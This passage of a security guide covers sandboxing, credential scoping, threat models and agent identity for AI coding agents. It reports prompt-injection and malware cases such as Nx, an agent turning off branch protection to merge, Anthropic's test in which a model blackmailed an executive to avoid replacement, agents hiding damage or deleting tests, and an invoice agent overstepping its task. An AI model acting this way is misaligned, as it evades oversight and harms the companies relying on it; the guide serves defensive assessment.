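A container gives programs their own file system, containing only what someone puts there. The whole agent can run inside it, including its file tools and MCP servers, so a container restricts more of the agent than a sandbox for commands does. A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly because it runs its own kernel, while a container shares the laptop's.

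An isolated environment keeps an agent away only from the files and credentials that the company leaves out of it. Developers often connect the project folder so that the agent can edit it, and they may connect a folder of credentials for convenience. The design in *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) shares no folders with the laptop and keeps account passwords, recovery secrets and administrators' browser sessions outside the virtual machine. However, its default firewall runs inside the virtual machine, where an agent with administrator rights could change the rules. A control is enforced only if the agent cannot administer it, so the user has to set any firm limit on network traffic from the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine.

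Many teams define a shared development container in the project's repository, but developers can still run Claude Code outside it. Anthropic therefore calls the container "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary". To make it compulsory, the company needs to use its device-management software to block the agent everywhere else.

### Remote services and the fall from 59 to 44

All these limits protect the laptop, but they do much less to protect the services the agent signs in to, because those services carry out its requests on their own machines. Vyskočil and colleagues at first assumed a container would be enough for their system, Terok. They soon added a firewall for outgoing traffic, a store that keeps credentials away from the agent, and a local copy of the code repository that holds the agent's changes until a person forwards them.

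Hiding a credential from an agent does not withdraw the access it gives, though the two are easily confused. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a setup in which the agent sees only a placeholder and a proxy on the host puts the real key into each outgoing request. Claude Code can do something similar. The agent then cannot leak the key, which is a real gain, but its requests still succeed, so its reach is unchanged.

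Suppose the company sandboxes the agent on the example laptop. The sandbox covers all the agent's tools, limits file reads to the project, and allows network traffic only to the code host. The credential helper stays outside the sandbox and still supplies the token, which the agent needs to upload its fix.

| Resource | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 40 | 40 | The code host is a permitted destination, and the token still works |
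| Storage buckets | 12 | 0 | The sandbox blocks the saved sign-in and the cloud provider's address |
| Database | 1 | 0 | The password is in another project, and the address is blocked |
| Mailbox and wiki | 2 | 0 | The browser sessions and both addresses are out of reach |
| Production services | 3 | 3 | The pipeline deploys changes from its own machines |
| Customer database | 1 | 1 | A production service holds the key |
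| Total | 59 | 44 | |

The sandbox blocks the agent's access to 15 resources, about a quarter of the total. The agent can still reach the live services and the customers' data by changing code on the code host, and the sandbox has to allow that connection for the agent to be useful. Blocking the customer database's address on the laptop would make no difference, because the laptop never connects to it.

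The service itself has to enforce any limit on these resources. For example, the code host could block changes to deployed code until a second person approves them. The rule would apply to every request made with the developer's token, from any machine, with or without a sandbox. The agent would then need a reviewer's approval to reach the last four resources, but it could still read all 40 repositories. Removing its access to the other 39 would require a narrower credential. Anthropic likewise advises companies to combine its sandbox with access rules at their cloud provider.

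The rule fails if the developer's own account can switch it off, because the agent uses that account. An assessor should check who has permission to edit the rule as well as what it restricts.

### Two small experiments

Two researchers have measured how agents behave with and without added limits. Goel gave an agent running GPT-5.1 five tools, for reading files, writing files, running terminal commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios 10 times without protection and 10 times with a simple mitigation, for 80 runs in all, and called a run unsafe if the agent went beyond the task, for instance by using a powerful tool unnecessarily or reading a secret.

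| Scenario | Mitigation | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the terminal when file tools would do | List of permitted tools | 40% | 0% | +36.4 seconds |
| Repository file contains hostile instructions | Content filter | 90% | 50% | +3,218.6 seconds |
| Environment variables hold secrets | Removal of the secrets | 100% | 0% | +22.7 seconds |
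| Pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy check | 100% | 0% | −207.9 seconds |

The protected agent completed as many tasks as before in three of the scenarios. With the shorter list of tools, its success rate fell from 70% to 60%.

Removing the secrets from the environment worked every time because there were none left to find. The content filter had to distinguish hostile text from legitimate text, and Goel attributes its poor result to how similar the two can look. Its retries also took about 54 minutes.

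There were too few runs to support much more than that. An agent that misbehaved in 26% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of ten runs, so a result of 0% does not show that the risk is gone. The filter's reduction in unsafe runs, from nine to five, could be due to chance. Goel also chose each mitigation for a fixed scenario and did not test it against an attacker who could adapt. Goel presents the results as an illustration, not as an estimate of how common the problems are.

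Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, tested two commercial products, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Gore describes the first round as a test of their default posture, but had set both agents to allow every action. The first-round scores therefore reflect how the agents behave with their protections relaxed, not as shipped. In the second round, Gore added a content filter, a skill scanner, a ban on deleting files through the terminal, and an operating-system sandbox. In each of the 23 tests, an agent earned one point for a pass and half a point for a mixed result.

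| Tests | Claude Code, before and after | Codex, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile content (9) | 66.7%, 66.7% | 61.1%, 61.1% |
| Skills (6) | 58.3%, 100% | 16.7%, 75.0% |
| Permitted tools (2) | 50.0%, 100% | 50.0%, 50.0% |
| Sandbox (6) | 58.3%, 100% | 50.0%, 83.3% |
| All (23) | 60.9%, 87.0% | 45.7%, 69.6% |

The filter for hostile content had the least effect, as in Goel's experiment. It reacted in only one of its nine tests and changed neither score. The sandbox did well, though Gore could not get its network filter to work alongside Codex's own proxy, which probably explains the points it missed. The skill scanner's large gains are harder to interpret because passing those tests required running the scanner.

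One of the two tests behind the 50% score for permitted tools checks only that the agent can write a file when it is allowed to, so an agent with no controls at all passes it. Codex's score did not change when Gore added the ban on deletion, so the same kind of rule helped only one of the two products. With 23 tests, a single changed result moves the overall score by more than four points.

In the study, Gore asked a third agent, Pi, to install a malicious MCP server. Pi has no built-in support for MCP servers, so it searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code, which nobody had mentioned, and installed the server there. A sandbox that restricted Pi to its own folders could have prevented this accident.

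### Reports of damaged and leaked files

The collection by Zhong and colleagues covers damage outside the laboratory. Its 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and concern 13 harnesses. Most (205) are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a public vulnerability database. The researchers left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

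Among the 207 incidents and attacks, agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44%, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm extended to system files, personal files or credentials outside the project. A sandbox confined to the project might have prevented much of this outside harm, but not the damage to the project's own files, which the agent has to be able to change. Among cases with a reported outcome, 40% involved permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

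Many reports had several causes. The model contributed to 168 reports, usually by taking an action the user had not intended. Weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218, and the user's handling of approvals to 105. Prompt injection appeared in only 21, so an assessor who plans only for attackers would miss most of what people reported.

None of these figures is a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble in the same period. People are also more likely to report a wiped disk than a small mistake they could undo. Claude Code has the most reports (97), followed by Codex (61), but that may reflect how many people use them. An AI agent first labelled most of the reports, and the researchers then reviewed its labels.

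In response, Zhong and colleagues built a different kind of enforced limit, a file system called YoloFS. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and the agent cannot accept them itself. It also asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, since nobody can undo a leak. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the changes from the other 3 were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%). YoloFS does not cover remote services, so on the example laptop it could not undo a change already uploaded to the code host.

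### How to confirm a limit

A setting shows only what someone intended, so an assessor needs to see the limit work. She has the agent attempt a harmless version of the forbidden action on test data. For example, she can put a file containing a made-up word in the developer's home folder and ask the agent to read it, to check that it cannot read outside the project. She tests the network limit with a test page on a server that the company runs. She tests a rule at the code host with a new, empty repository, which she leaves out of the count of repositories.

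She tries each action three ways:

1. Outside the limit, with the same account. This should succeed. If it fails, the test is broken or the sign-in has expired, and a later failure would prove nothing.
2. Inside the limit, where it should fail.
3. Inside the limit, with a similar action that the company permits. This should succeed, or the control may simply have stopped the agent from working. Gore pairs tests in this way, with one folder the agent may write to and one it may not.

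An attempt to break a limit has to go through the tool that the limit covers. Anthropic warns that commands a person types into Claude Code's command prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so a test typed there usually doesn't check the sandbox. File tools and MCP servers need separate tests. If the model declines to make the attempt, the assessor still doesn't know whether the limit would have stopped it. OpenAI supplies a command that runs any program under Codex's sandbox, so the assessor can test that sandbox without relying on the model.

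She then checks the test server's log, which is better evidence than the agent's summary. In the reports that recorded how the agent reacted, Zhong and colleagues found that it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. If the log contains no request, something stopped the agent before it reached the server. If it contains a request that the server refused, the server's own rule blocked it, and the laptop's network limit may not be working.

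Finally, the assessor records who can switch the control off and what happens if it fails to start. By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if a component is missing, and on Windows the sandbox works only inside WSL. Administrators can make the program refuse to start instead, and can stop it from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. The University of Vermont notes that employees cannot undo an administrator's deny rule but can widen what sandboxed commands may read. Anthropic has a setting that stops them from doing so, and the assessor should check whether the company uses it.

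For its own staff, OpenAI requires Codex to run inside a sandbox and centrally manages the list of permitted network destinations. Other companies can impose similar rules, which Codex downloads from OpenAI's service. But OpenAI says that if the download fails and the laptop has no valid saved copy, Codex runs without the rules. The administrator's console would still show them, so the assessor has to test on the laptop.

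## How the threat model changes when an employee's tool can act

An enforced limit on an agent is worth having only if it blocks something that could plausibly happen, so an assessor needs a threat model to decide what to block. Many companies already have one for insiders, the employees and contractors who harm a company through access it gave them. That model is a natural starting point because an agent on a developer's laptop has an insider's access, but much of the model depends on how people behave.

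### What insider-threat models assume about a person

CERT researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have collected records of more than 3,000 insider incidents since 2001. The collection includes only incidents that led to a conviction or a finding of liability, so it would exclude most accidents involving agents. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines insider threat as the potential for an individual who has or had authorised access to harm the organisation, deliberately or by accident. Its advice assumes, sometimes implicitly, that the individual has legitimate access, a motive, limited time and knowledge, a fear of consequences, and habits that change in visible ways.

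Legitimate access carries over to agents almost unchanged, because services accept the agent's requests as the developer's. But the agent's access goes out of date much faster. Gardner and colleagues advise companies to review an employee's permissions whenever she changes roles, and at least once a year. A developer may change roles every few years, but an agent gets a new task with every request. It could need access to a second repository for one task and no longer need it half an hour later.

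Motive is less useful for assessing agents than for assessing employees. The most common stresses in CERT's records are dismissal (375 incidents) and resignation (245), and Gardner and colleagues write that the vast majority of insiders started out committed and loyal. An agent has no job to lose and no debts, so background checks and considerate managers cannot make it safer. It can also acquire a harmful purpose within minutes from something it reads, with no earlier signs that anyone could have noticed. The guide also covers accidents, which need no motive and which agents have too. In one, a tired bank teller fell asleep at the keyboard and transferred millions of dollars.

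People also need time to do harm, and they know only part of the company. One financial analyst in the guide came to the office every Sunday for two years and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records each time, more than two million in all. His employer had about a hundred Sundays to catch him, but thought he was hardworking. An agent with the same access might copy the records in one session, without having to know in advance where they were. On the example laptop, the developer may have forgotten that the other project's file contains the database password, but an agent could find it in a routine search. An outsider who controls the agent can know even less about the company than an employee does, because they can ask the agent to look around.

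Traditional security relies heavily on deterrence, the theory that people obey rules because they fear getting caught and punished. An agent has no such fear. The employee using it may not either if she expects to blame the agent, which is easier when the logs show one name for both. Deterrence also supports the two-person rule, which requires two people for a sensitive action. Gardner and colleagues note that employees are less likely to act maliciously if they must find an accomplice. But if one developer's agent writes a change and a colleague's agent approves it, the same hidden text could steer both agents. The company would need an approval that only a person can give, such as a touch on a physical security key.

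Finally, the guide recommends recording each employee's normal activity and looking for departures, such as work at odd hours or unusually large downloads. These signals become much weaker when employees use agents, because a developer's agent running overnight may open thousands of files at three in the morning for good reasons. Gardner and colleagues warn that a record of normal activity may already include misconduct that nobody has noticed. If the company starts recording after it adopts agents, the record will also include the agents' mistakes. An agent's session, unlike a person's thinking, usually leaves a transcript of requests and actions. That transcript is probably a better place to look for trouble than the employee's working hours, provided that the agent cannot edit it.

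### Who or what drives the agent

Because so few of the assumptions still hold, an assessor can build the threat model around the driver, meaning whoever or whatever is steering the agent. The agent has the same access in every row below. An independent boundary is a limit that neither the driver nor the agent can change.

| Driver | Path from influence to effect on the example laptop | Independent boundary |
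|---|---|---|
| Honest employee with an unclear request | The developer types "get this live", and the agent changes code that the pipeline deploys | The code host requires a second person's approval |
| Malicious employee | The developer has the agent add code that copies the customer database, and calls it debugging | A second person's approval, and logs that the developer's account cannot delete |
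| Outsider who plants text | A comment in the repository tells the agent to send files to a stranger's website | A network limit that the agent cannot edit |
| Malicious software on the laptop | An infected package starts the agent and has it search for credentials | Credentials that expire quickly, and a network limit on every program |
| The agent's own shortcut | A rule blocks the agent's change, so the agent switches the rule off | Only a separate administrator's account can edit the rule |

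Whether a boundary is independent depends on what is driving the agent. An approval prompt goes to the developer, who may catch planted text or a shortcut by the agent if they read the prompt carefully. The prompt is useless against a malicious developer, who will approve the action, and against malicious software that starts the agent with approval prompts turned off. An assessor who lists approval prompts as a control should say which of these drivers they are supposed to stop.

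A malicious employee gains most from an agent that has more access than she does. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and can write to files on every company device. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The employee could not have deleted the logs herself, and her request looks like routine maintenance. On the example laptop, the agent has only the developer's access, so a malicious developer would gain speed, skill and an excuse, but no new permissions.

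Malicious software has already used agents in this way. In August 2025, attackers published infected versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. When a developer installed one, its code looked for AI coding agents on the machine, started them with their approval prompts off, and told them to search for files worth stealing. It then posted the stolen data in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

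The software already had the developer's access because it ran under their account. It used the agents to do the searching, which attackers would otherwise have to write their own code to do. A sandbox around the agent would not have stopped the rest of the malicious program from reading the same files. A network limit that allowed connections to GitHub would also have failed, and the limit on the example laptop similarly allows connections to the code host. To close that gap, the company would need to block the creation of public repositories at the code host.

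It can be hard to tell an unclear request from a shortcut. One test is whether clearer wording would have prevented the harm. If a developer says "delete the old branches" and the agent deletes one that a colleague still needs, listing the branches to delete would have prevented the mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running for as long as possible and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. A clearer request might help there too, but only if somebody had thought of that shortcut in advance. Nobody can foresee every shortcut, so the company also needs to limit who can switch off updates.

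### STRIDE with the agent as an actor

STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). An analyst diagrams the system's people, programs and stored data, with arrows for the data that moves between them, and then goes through the checklist for each part of the diagram.

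OpenAI recommends STRIDE for agents, and suggests thinking of an agent as an actor in the company, not merely as a service that calls a model. The analyst should also keep the agent in the diagram as a program, because drawing it only as a user would skip four of the six threat checks. In the usual version of STRIDE, she checks a program for all six threats, but checks an outside actor, such as a customer, only for spoofing and repudiation, because she cannot change how that actor works.

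On the example laptop, she would go through the list in both directions:

| Threat | Something acts on the agent | The agent acts on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A false MCP server poses as the company wiki | The agent's requests reach the code host as the developer's |
| Tampering | A package changes the agent's settings | The agent changes code that runs in production |
| Repudiation | An employee denies having given an instruction | The agent deletes the record of what it did |
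| Information disclosure | Another program reads passwords in a saved session | The agent sends customer data to an outside website |
| Denial of service | A document sends the agent into an endless task | The agent repeats a request until a service fails |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger's text gains the use of the developer's access | The agent uses access that nobody granted it |

The middle column is ordinary software security. An assessor who treated the agent only as a component would probably fill it in and stop.

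STRIDE is hard to apply to actions that every system permits but nobody wanted. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the payment rules, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which was not part of the agent's task. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because its rules do not cover renewals.

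No payment system would report an elevation of privilege in this case. The analyst will identify the renewal as one only if she compares it with the access somebody granted for the task, not with what the account is allowed to do. She therefore needs to write down the task before starting the checklist.

OpenAI adds some failures to test for that STRIDE tends to scatter across categories, including approved tools that combine to produce an unintended result, and harmful text that stays in an agent's memory and influences later tasks. For a large system, OpenAI suggests first modelling the parts separately, starting with the credentials, the machine and software the agent runs on, the points where the company enforces its rules, and the connected tools. When testing a path, the assessor should hide the hostile instruction in otherwise useful material, because an agent may ignore a page that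 contains only an attack but follow the same instruction inside a genuine installation guide.

### Pluto Security's customer data

*Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from Pluto Security, a vendor that monitors its customers' AI use. In September and October 2026, Pluto recorded 74,037 findings in AI conversations that it rated medium risk or higher. It classed 55% of them, or about 40,700, as tool misuse, in which an agent used tools it legitimately had in a way that put data or systems at risk. Fewer than 1% involved a prompt injection that took over the agent's goal.

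In one case, a developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's branch protection rules blocked it. Because its account could edit those rules, the agent was able to get around them by switching the protection off, merging the change and switching the protection back on. Pluto found this in the agent's conversation log. An assessor who looked at the settings before and after would have seen the protection in force both times. The developer's request was clear and legitimate, and no attacker was involved.

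Pluto counted findings rather than incidents, and its customers are not a random sample of companies. The data may also undercount attacks, because a good prompt injection makes the agent's behaviour look like ordinary work, whereas a disabled safeguard is easy to spot. Even so, prompt injection was also uncommon in the reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected.

Pluto also found that in 94% of organisations with heavy agent use, at least one session ran with permission prompts off. Heavy use means 1,000 or more sessions a month that report a permission setting. The figure sounds alarming, but with that many sessions, even a rare habit will show up somewhere. If 0.28% of sessions ran without prompts, independently of one another, the chance of at least one among 1,000 would be

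1 − (1 − 0.0028)^1000 ≈ 0.94

The practice could therefore be nearly universal or limited to about three sessions in a thousand. Yotam Perkal, Pluto's director of security research, also points out that the 94% is not a share of users.

Pluto also reports that on 47% of the machines with a critical alert, an agent had deleted a folder and everything in it. Developers routinely do this to clear out old build files, and Pluto treats these cases as matches to a pattern, not as confirmed attacks.

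In the median organisation, more than half of the people who use coding agents are not developers. Pluto has compared sessions by what they produce but not by the user's role, so it is unclear whether non-developers cause most of the trouble. In September, it rated 10.2% of sessions that produced code as medium risk or higher, along with 10.6% of those that produced automations or agents, but only 3.2% of those that produced something else, such as a document. Perkal concludes that risk depends more on what a conversation builds than on who builds it. The data support a link between risk and what is built, but nobody has measured the effect of who builds it. Sessions that produce code may also involve more tool use, which would give Pluto's software more to flag.

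### Why frequent threats may not be the worst

Tool misuse accounts for 55% of findings and prompt injection for less than 1%. If both did similar damage, a company would be right to spend its money on tool misuse. The two would cause equal total harm only if an average prompt injection did more than 55 times as much harm as an average case of tool misuse.

A ratio of that size is quite possible. An agent usually makes mistakes while it works on its task, and many of them set the work back by an afternoon. An attacker chooses a target. Only 1 of the 59 resources on the example laptop is the customer database, and an agent fixing a bug has no particular reason to access it, but an attacker who controlled the agent would look for it. Attackers can also reuse a method that works at hundreds of companies, so a threat that is rare this year may be common next year.

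SecurityInfoWatch's *Straiker Report Highlights Security Risks Across Enterprise AI Agents* describes more than 1,700 successful attacks that researchers at Straiker, a security company, carried out on agents for coding and office work. Of the successful attacks on coding agents, 36% let the researchers run their own code on a developer's machine. This percentage excludes failed attacks, so it measures severity, not how often attacks succeed. Straiker also chose the scenarios. Its figure and Pluto's can both be right, because Straiker studied agents under attack, while Pluto studied agents that mostly were not.

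Some mistakes are also severe, as when PocketOS lost its production database without any attacker. An assessor therefore has to trace each driver to the worst effect it could have, rather than assume that mistakes are frequent and mild and attacks are rare and serious. Two drivers may also have the same effect. Requiring a second person to approve code before it goes into production would stop both careless and hostile changes, so the company can justify the requirement without knowing which is more likely.

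### Motive and the blackmail test

Experiments have shown that pursuing a goal can lead a model to act in ways that would be misconduct in an employee, even though an agent has none of the grievances that CERT's researchers look for. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. When the researchers had also given it a goal, the model blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, according to Zorz. Adding three rules to its instructions reduced this to 37%.

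Anthropic designed the test to be artificial and says it has not seen such behaviour in real deployments. It has also replaced Claude Opus 4 several times since, so neither percentage is an estimate for a current agent. The result is still of some historical use to a threat model because it showed that a model could act against the organisation it worked for without an attacker or a long-held grudge, since its situation included both the goal and the obstacle. It also showed that written rules could greatly reduce this behaviour and still fail in more than a third of runs.

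Pluto proposes something similar to those rules. Companies would write their values, which Pluto calls morals, in plain language and give them to every agent before it starts work. In an early case, a coding agent refused to loosen a rule about approving changes and referred the developer to the security team. This is the opposite of what happened with the branch protection, but Pluto has not published statistics on how often it works. Pluto counts a case when the agent's reply names a moral as the reason, so the evidence for the agent's motive is its own account. However good the results, morals are a stated limit, and Pluto itself recommends fixed rules as the final barrier.

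An assessor can ask which obstacles an agent is likely to meet in its task and what it would gain by going around them, without settling whether it has motives in the human sense. For an agent that has to make a failing test pass, the obvious shortcut is to delete the test. The developer might catch this in review, but requiring a second person to review every change to the tests would be more dependable.

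### Insider, tool or confused deputy

Security specialists describe agents differently, and their descriptions affect which protections a company considers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still treats insiders as people. Its *Defining Insider Threats* covers malicious, complacent and unintentional harm by someone with authorised access to an organisation or an understanding of it. In September 2026, CISA revised its guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, but not AI's wider role in insider incidents.

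Several security executives consider this too narrow. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint counts AI agents as insiders, alongside contractors and vendors. He argues that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He points out that agents with legitimate credentials can still improvise.

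Treating agents as insiders makes sense for access, since separation of duties, least privilege and close attention to authorised accounts all apply to them. Other parts of an insider programme, such as exit interviews or help with money troubles, do not apply, and a company that used the programme unchanged for its agents would waste much of the effort. Calling an agent an insider can also distract from the employee. The code host does not distinguish an agent under the developer's account from the developer, who may be misusing the agent.

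Calling the agent a tool rightly keeps responsibility for the outcome with the person or organisation that deployed it, which is where OpenAI places it. But people expect a tool to do what its user directs. An assessor who took the word literally would ask what employees want to do with the agent and miss the subscription renewal, which no employee had asked for.

Hardy's confused deputy fits the outsider's planted text very well, and it also fits the employee who had another agent delete the firewall logs. It does not fit the branch protection case, where nobody induced the agent to do more than merge a change. It also fits the Nx attack poorly, because the malicious software already had the developer's authority. An assessor who relied on this description would look carefully at what the agent reads but could overlook what it might do unprompted.

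None of the three is right for every driver. "Confused deputy" is the most exact, and for that reason it covers the least.

### Whether agents add new risk

Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through inherited access. There are good reasons for this view. Before anyone installed an agent, the example laptop could already reach all 59 resources, and so could a thief with the developer's password. Reducing unnecessary access also limits the harm from every driver at once, which most AI-specific protections cannot do.

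But Gardner and colleagues define insider risk as the impact of a threat together with its likelihood. Suppose the agent raises the yearly chance that somebody uses this laptop to wreck a live service from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 (both figures are invented). The company's expected loss from that harm becomes 20 times as large, although no permission has changed. "Amplify" seems to allow for this, so part of the disagreement is only about whether a greater likelihood of an old harm counts as a new risk.

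An agent also gives outsiders a new route to an employee's access. Before the developer used an agent, a stranger who wrote a comment in a public repository had no access to anything at the company. He could have tried to trick the developer, but a developer would probably be suspicious of a request for a password in a code comment. An agent might act on it. Agents can also be granted new access, for example when an employee creates credentials for an MCP server, and the risk from that access is not inherited from the laptop.

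The Australian Signals Directorate takes a position between the two. It advises organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, but warns that an agent's autonomy can amplify ordinary risks and that controls designed for people do not always work for agents. That position seems about right. A company that took Cosgrove's title at face value would sensibly clear out old tokens and passwords, but it might keep its old estimate of how likely anyone was to misuse the rest.

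## Giving agents their own identity and narrower credentials

When the agent on the example laptop uploads a change, it presents the developer's token, so the code host records that the developer made the change, just as it would if the developer had typed the upload command by hand. The attribution problem is that the service can't distinguish an agent from the employee whose sign-in it uses.

Suppose planted text has steered the agent for an afternoon while it used the developer's token, and the code host's log lists 30 changes under the developer's name. To decide which to reverse, an investigator has to compare the log with the agent's transcript, if the laptop still has it. To stop the agent, the company has to cancel the token, which stops the developer too. The code host also can't require extra approval for the agent's changes without requiring it for all of the developer's changes.

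The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's, 31% let agents run under employees' identities, and 43% use shared service accounts for them. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey of 228 respondents and helped write the questions.

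The security company Illumio published a larger survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that 26% had seen an agent or AI tool connect to a system without security approval. These figures are self-reported. Some respondents may also have counted logs that record an agent's actions under an employee's name, so the share who could identify the agent behind each action may be below 49%.

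### Four kinds of failure in five incidents

Ganesan reviews five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and identifies four classes of failure, one of which is missing attribution:

| Failure class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | Any program on the machine can read the credential, and whoever holds it can use it from anywhere | The database password in another project's file |
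| Controls inside the agent | The safeguards run in the process they are supposed to restrain | An approval prompt that a project's settings can turn off |
| Over-broad scope | The credential allows more than the task needs, and for longer | A token for 40 repositories |
| Missing attribution | The service can't tell the agent from the employee, and nothing links an action to the person who authorised it | Uploads under the developer's name |

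The incidents themselves were:

| Incident | What happened | Root cause |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server, 2025 | A malicious issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) in a public repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones | One token covered every repository the user could reach |
| Comment and Control, 2026 | The crafted title of a proposed code change took over agents in build pipelines, which leaked secrets | The agents' environment held the secrets, and outside text reached the agents as instructions |
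| Attacks on coding agents, 2025–2026 | Crafted branch names stole tokens, and settings files in repositories bypassed trust prompts | A repository's content could disable the agent's own controls |
| Nx, 2025 | Infected packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines | Any local program could read the tokens and keys on disk |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025–2026 | Malware stole publishing tokens and copied itself into packages that its victims maintained | The tokens lasted a long time and worked from any machine |

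Missing attribution makes an incident harder to investigate and stop, but it was not the root cause of any of the five. A service that identified the calling agent could still have let it publish the private repositories. Ganesan chose the incidents to illustrate different mechanisms, so they don't show which kind of failure is most common.

### Amazon's Kiro disruption

People may agree on which tool made a change and still disagree about what went wrong. In December 2025, a disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises their account, in which the interruption lasted 13 hours. A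 senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

Amazon confirms the disruption but attributes it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says a misconfigured role caused the problem, which could also have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon adds that the disruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected its cloud, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that this incident took place elsewhere in the company.

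The two accounts of the December disruption conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's point about the role is sound, because the role would have allowed the deletion whoever used it. But its statement does not address what Kiro decided to do, and an engineer with the same access might have chosen a smaller repair. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the settings, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which would help whichever account is right.

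### Five ways for an agent to sign in

A company can change how an agent identifies itself, what its credential allows, or both. The main designs are:

| Design | How the agent gets access | Whom the service records | What remains inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | A token that identifies the developer | The developer | Everything the token allows that nobody chose for the agent |
| On-behalf-of token | A token that names the developer and the agent | Both | The developer's rights, up to the token's limits |
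| Separate identity | An account of the agent's own | The agent | Nothing at that service if someone chose its rights, but everything else on the laptop |
| Token exchange | A narrow token that soon expires, in return for another token | Whoever the new token names | Whatever the original token allows, if the agent can still use it |
| Broker | Another program holds the credential and makes the request | Usually the broker, which must keep its own record of the agent | Any route around the broker |

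*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines "impersonation" and "delegation". When an agent impersonates a developer, it has all the developer's rights within some defined context, and the service can't distinguish the two. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as the developer's representative.

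Limiting an agent's access and attributing its actions correctly are separate problems, and a company can solve one without solving the other. The agent on the example laptop impersonates the developer without any restriction. The company could instead issue a token that identifies the developer but works for only one repository and one hour. The agent would then have far less access, but the log would still wrongly attribute its actions to the developer.

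An on-behalf-of token fixes attribution by naming the developer as the subject and the agent as the actor. The code host can then record both and require a second approval for the agent's changes only. But the agent's rights still come from the developer, so if the token covers everything the developer may do, the agent can still use all 40 repositories.

Support for these tokens is uneven. The exchange standard lets the server that issues tokens decide whether to name both parties. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an actor across token types. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* for AI agents proposed asking the user to consent to a named agent, but that draft is no longer active. Even when a token names the agent, the service's log may not, so an assessor should have the agent make a harmless change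 and check whether the log names it.

### A separate identity

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose treating an agent as a workload, a running program with its own identity. Each agent has exactly one identifier and proves it with a short-lived credential. They call static API keys an "antipattern" because such keys don't convey an identity, tend to last a long time and are hard to replace. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them. If the agent acts for a user, the draft requires the audit trail to show this. According to the IETF's page for the draft, a working group has adopted it and replaced it with a successor.

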